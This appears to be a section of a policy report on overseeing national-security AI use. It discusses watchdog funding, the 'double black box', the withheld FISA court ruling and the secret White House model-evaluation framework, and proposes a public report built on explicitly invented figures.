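Congress is the cleanest source of money because its funding wouldn't leave overseers indebted to a supplier. It could give them another $5 million by adding about 0.6% to GAO's budget. But lawmakers have their own reasons to keep watchdogs weak. For fiscal year 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget almost in half, to about $415 million, though the final law left it roughly unchanged. Executive branch watchdogs also have to worry about the White House, whose budget office temporarily withheld money from the inspectors general's shared council in fall 2025.

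Overseers could spend that money on engineers. At roughly $270,000 a year each for salary and benefits, $5 million would pay for about 18 of them for a year. They could work with any supplier's models, so they would still be useful if an agency changed suppliers. Hiring them would be difficult because federal pay rules cap most salaries at around $200,000 and AI companies pay their engineers far more. Other overseers could set up smaller versions of the science and technology team that GAO has had since 2019.

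Outside groups sometimes pay for Congress's AI experts. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The association said the companies had no role in choosing or placing the fellows. Such fellows bring skills that Congress lacks. Taking money from several companies reduces any one company's influence, but all five would like Congress to regulate AI lightly.

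A fund with compulsory payments would be better because no supplier could choose which overseer to support. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and a company cannot stop paying just because the agency rejected its drug. Congress could similarly charge AI suppliers a small percentage of their national security contracts and let an independent board divide the money among overseers. A 1% fee on $500 million of contracts would raise $5 million a year, as much as OpenAI has promised in total. The companies would probably pass some of the cost on to the agencies, and critics of the drug fees argue that an agency can become too attentive to an industry that pays for it.

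Congress could also revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers on technical subjects from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. By then it cost about $20 million a year. The law that created the office was never repealed, so Congress would only need to provide money and appoint people. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it, only slightly more than OpenAI's offer, but Congress left the money out of the final budget. The old office mainly wrote long policy studies. A new one would be more useful for oversight if it also had engineers with security clearances whom committees could borrow for a few weeks.

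OpenAI has called for stronger public expertise. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, the government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. CAISI could test review tools from several suppliers and publish their error rates, so that each overseer would not have to. It would be less suited to helping with investigations, because its leaders answer to the same president as the agencies under review.

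An overseer can also do without an account with a supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The supplier then cannot see the questions, raise the price or cut off access. The overseer must pay for the computers and the staff to maintain them, and security officials may rule out some models because of who made them. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM model that Hugging Face used after the July attack, has been on a US export blacklist since January 2025. OpenAI released its own open-weight models in August 2025, and the larger one can run on a single high-end processor. It is much weaker than OpenAI's best models of 2026, but an inspector general could use it to search and sort secret records without OpenAI learning of the investigation.

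## What the public can learn when the findings are secret

OpenAI said that only authorized officials would see a review's findings, yet it will judge its initiative partly by whether the public has stronger reasons to trust the government's AI. A reassuring secret report may give a senator good reason to trust an agency, but voters can't read it and have only the senator's word to rely on.

Read literally, the rule would stop an inspector general who joined a pilot from publishing even the number of violations, though OpenAI may have meant it mainly to keep itself and other outsiders away from the evidence. An overseer could avoid this restriction by insisting on a clause that lets it publish whatever the law governing it allows.

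### The double black box

The best-known account of the problem is *The Double Black Box* (2025) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer. Deeks argued that national security decisions were already among a government's most consequential and least transparent, and that AI makes them even harder to oversee. In a podcast interview of the same title (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks described the outer box as the traditional secrecy around national security. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its users may not understand.

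Government secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make each other worse. A reviewer with a clearance can usually get past the secrecy and ask an official for reasons, but an official who relied on an AI system may have none to give. Secrecy also keeps out the academics and hobbyists who find many of the flaws in commercial models. Patel (2025) pointed out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, that agencies do most of their AI work in classified settings.

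Since the public can't examine secret programs, Deeks asks who could do so on its behalf. Congress is the obvious candidate, but Just Security's *The Double Black Box* noted that it is thinly staffed. Deeks also considers courts and the executive branch's own lawyers and inspectors, as well as technology companies and foreign allies, which are outsiders but sometimes see secret programs. In 2023 Deeks suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI like covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees.

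The events of 2026 suggest that companies are a poor substitute. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it lost its government business after it objected to the terms. Allies have some leverage because they can refuse to share data, but they usually do so quietly. The covert action model would put more decisions in front of a few members of Congress, but the public would learn about as much as it does now.

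*Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a Higher Education Whisperer blog post about a lecture by Deeks, argued against her that the inner box need not be opaque, because engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. Some simple systems can do this, but a language model's account of its own reasons is unreliable.

A better objection is that the outer box, government secrecy, matters much more than the opacity of the AI. Investigators of the Minab school strike could see that the target data was old without understanding a neural network, and the public is still waiting for a report that people wrote. An AI system with a good log may even provide a clearer record than an official's memory. Deeks's account fits best where a model combines thousands of signals into a single threat score, because even a complete log might not explain the score.

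### How secret overseers report to the public

The public has probably learned the most about surveillance from court opinions. US law requires the director of national intelligence to review significant opinions of the surveillance court for release. The director's office, ODNI, published an opinion from March 2025 that included the court's legal analysis but blacked out details of targets, techniques and technology. The executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and ODNI said it had checked for this in its review for another release.

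Such opinions can reveal failures that official statistics miss. One opinion, which the government declassified in 2025, concerned an FBI search tool called the "participants filter". With it, agents could single out anyone who had communicated with a surveillance target and then open that person's messages. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarized reporting by WIRED, the Justice Department had told the court in February 2025 that the tool was running searches nobody counted. The FBI switched the filter off and later turned on a rebuilt version.

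ODNI also publishes annual statistics. By its count, the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. Much of that drop may be real, but the totals presumably left out any searches made with the filter.

Compliance rates have the same weakness. Agency fact sheets from March 2026 gave the FBI a rate of 98.9%. Suppose analysts made 10,000 searches and 9,890 of them followed the rules, which is 98.9%. If a filter ran another 1,000 searches that nobody counted or approved, the true rate would be 9,890 out of 11,000, or about 90%. An agency that adopts AI agents could easily repeat this mistake, because it has to decide whether an agent's 300 queries count as 300 searches, one, or none.

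Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1872*, the director may withhold an entire opinion to protect national security, but the attorney general must then write an unclassified summary of its important legal interpretation for the public. Similarly, inspectors general often publish shortened versions of classified reports.

Members of a committee can also warn that something is wrong without saying what it is. In a speech in March, Senator Ron Wyden described an example of "secret law" under Section 702 and predicted that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned of it. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* that people had learned over decades to take Wyden's warnings seriously. Wyden had asked James Clapper the question about NSA collection in 2013, months before leaked documents showed why he had asked.

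A member who wants to go further has few good options. The Constitution protects what members say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate could still punish a member who did this. Its rules let the Intelligence Committee vote to publish secrets, but if the president objects, the full Senate decides. The House has a similar rule, which its Intelligence Committee used in 2018 to release rival memos about the surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. FPRI's *Why So Secret?* (2018) argued that those releases had only politicized the process. Overseers, too, can mislead the public by choosing which secrets to publish.

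### The withheld surveillance ruling

In October 2026, Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the Trump administration of illegally hiding a March 17 ruling by the surveillance court. The ruling allows Section 702 collection to continue until March 2027, but the court objected to search filters that let analysts extract Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The *New York Times* reported in April that the court considered using these filters to be a search of Americans and ordered agencies to rebuild the filters.

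The reasoning could also apply to AI agents that sort intercepted messages by the Americans who appear in them. Congress is arguing about when a search should require a warrant, but it cannot openly debate what the court considers a search.

Overseers tried several times to get the ruling released. The Intercept (2026) reported that in April, as a concession to Wyden, Senate Intelligence Committee leaders Tom Cotton and Mark Warner agreed to request its release. They asked the administration to publish it by May 15, but the administration ignored the request, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, issued by the senator's office. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that they could read a classified letter describing the court's findings in a secure office. Only senators and their cleared staff had access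 to the letter.

The administration has mostly promised to publish the ruling instead of defending its secrecy. Attorney General Todd Blanche, asked in writing in July whether he would declassify it within 180 days, answered "Yes." Jay Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, said before his confirmation that the government was "working arduously" on it. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline passed on September 13. Wyden and Schiff asked for an explanation, and the names of the officials responsible, by November 6. The White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer WIRED's questions. Senator Alex Padilla said the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling. That may be why officials want to wait, but the statute's exception covers national security, not appeals.

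The government has one possible technical defense. The statute's 180 days run from the start of the declassification review, not from the date of the ruling. But the administration's own public documents give the deadline as "within 180 days of issuance", and the defense gets weaker with time. If officials began the review when Cotton and Warner wrote on May 1, the deadline was October 28. For the deadline not to have passed by December 6, the review must have started on June 9 or later, almost three months after the ruling.

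On November 24, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ODNI had agreed on October 15 to process EPIC's request quickly, but then did not answer two emails asking about progress. The ruling was still secret on November 28.

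Eight days after the ruling, however, Representative Himes's office (2026) said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since Congress reformed Section 702 in 2024. Wyden and Himes could both be right, because a badly designed filter can cause thousands of violations that nobody intended. Voters cannot tell how serious the violations were until they can read the ruling.

### The White House's unpublished framework

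A dispute in August was about the government's review of AI companies, not of its own agencies. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary process for testing the most advanced models before release. On August 4, White House officials discussed the new framework for this testing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would see the details.

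Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to the administration's "opaque" standards the same day, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. In their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off access to American ones. MeriTalk reported that the senators wanted a public framework set by statute, and that the administration had not disclosed what its own framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

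Some secrecy is justified, because a company that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which dangerous abilities the government does not check for. But the White House could still name the kinds of risk it tests for, the companies that take part and the consequences of failing, just as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret.

Two weeks before OpenAI launched an initiative that promised the public better reasons for trust, the company knew rules that the public did not. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complained more broadly that a handful of executives and officials are making major decisions about AI in closed meetings, and cited a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development.

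### The case for secrecy

A government can easily lose access to another country's communications by revealing what it has intercepted. In 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to a much stronger cipher, and Britain could no longer read its diplomatic messages. The disclosure did lasting damage even though it was true and concerned a matter of real public interest.

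Using AI gives agencies new kinds of information to keep secret. If an inspector general reported that a model often missed threats written in a particular dialect, people planning an attack might start using it. Facts that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when combined. For example, usage figures showing a sudden rise in one agency's use of translation software could reveal a new operation. Some secrecy also protects the privacy of people whose messages an agency has collected.

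These arguments are strong for hiding targets, methods, current operations and specific weaknesses, but much weaker for hiding how often an agency broke the rules. Publishing totals is already routine. ODNI disclosed that Section 702 collection had almost 292,000 foreign targets in 2024, and the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner reports serious errors every year.

### A report that an overseer could publish

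Suppose an inspector general reviews an intelligence agency's AI-assisted decisions for a year and publishes these invented figures six months later.

| Published figure | Example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decisions | About 40,000 | How much the agency relies on AI |
| Decisions picked at random for review | 2,000 | How hard the inspectors looked |
| Access refused | 100 of the 2,000 | How much the inspectors could not check |
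| Violations found in the sample | 14 of the 1,900 reviewed | Roughly how common violations are |
| Violations found through complaints or software flags | 36 | What the sample missed |
| Median time to correction | 41 days | How fast the agency fixes problems |
| Violations uncorrected after six months | 5 | Whether it leaves some unfixed |

The sample has a violation rate of about 0.7%. If the 100 refused records were no worse than the rest, the agency probably committed between 160 and 490 violations in the year. If all 100 were violations, the rate would be 5.7%, which implies about 2,280 violations in the year. The number of refusals may therefore be the most important figure in the report, and an agency that wanted a good result would have a reason to refuse fewer records.

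The inspector general should keep the other 36 violations out of the estimate, because inspectors found them by looking where violations were likely. The report would also have to define "AI-assisted decision", or the agency could improve its figures by changing the definition.

None of these figures identifies a target, a source or a model's weakness. The inspector general could also round the total and combine small categories so that nobody could work out how many decisions concerned one country. A small unit with a single secret program might still have to report its figures as part of a larger agency's.

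Totals count a missing signature and an unlawful airstrike as one violation each, so the report would need a separate count of violations that affected someone's life or liberty, with a short account of each once the operation was over. The report would also be only as credible as the inspector general. If the president had just dismissed the previous inspector general, readers might reasonably doubt even accurate numbers.

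### What outside groups can add

The outside groups that OpenAI has promised to consult will not see an agency's records, so they cannot confirm that the agency obeyed the law, and OpenAI should not imply that they have. They can still help evaluate the tools. A university team, for example, could plant violations in a set of fictional records and publish how many a pilot tool finds. Civil liberties groups could say which mistakes matter most to the people under surveillance. They could also help design a public report like the one above before any agency has results it might want to hide.

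Groups can also push for disclosure. ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge* described a failed attempt to establish a constitutional right to read the surveillance court's opinions. Groups therefore depend on statutes such as the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified material. Lawsuits under the act sometimes succeed. In 2013, one by the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped force the release of a 2011 opinion in which the surveillance court had found some NSA collection unconstitutional. In October, Demand Progress and 22 others urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 while the March ruling stayed secret.

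OpenAI could ask the government to give a few outside experts security clearances, but those experts would be bound by the same secrecy as the officials. It could do more for the public by releasing information it already controls, such as the full unclassified terms of its military contract. It could also publish the names of the groups it consults, what they advised, and why it rejected any of that advice.
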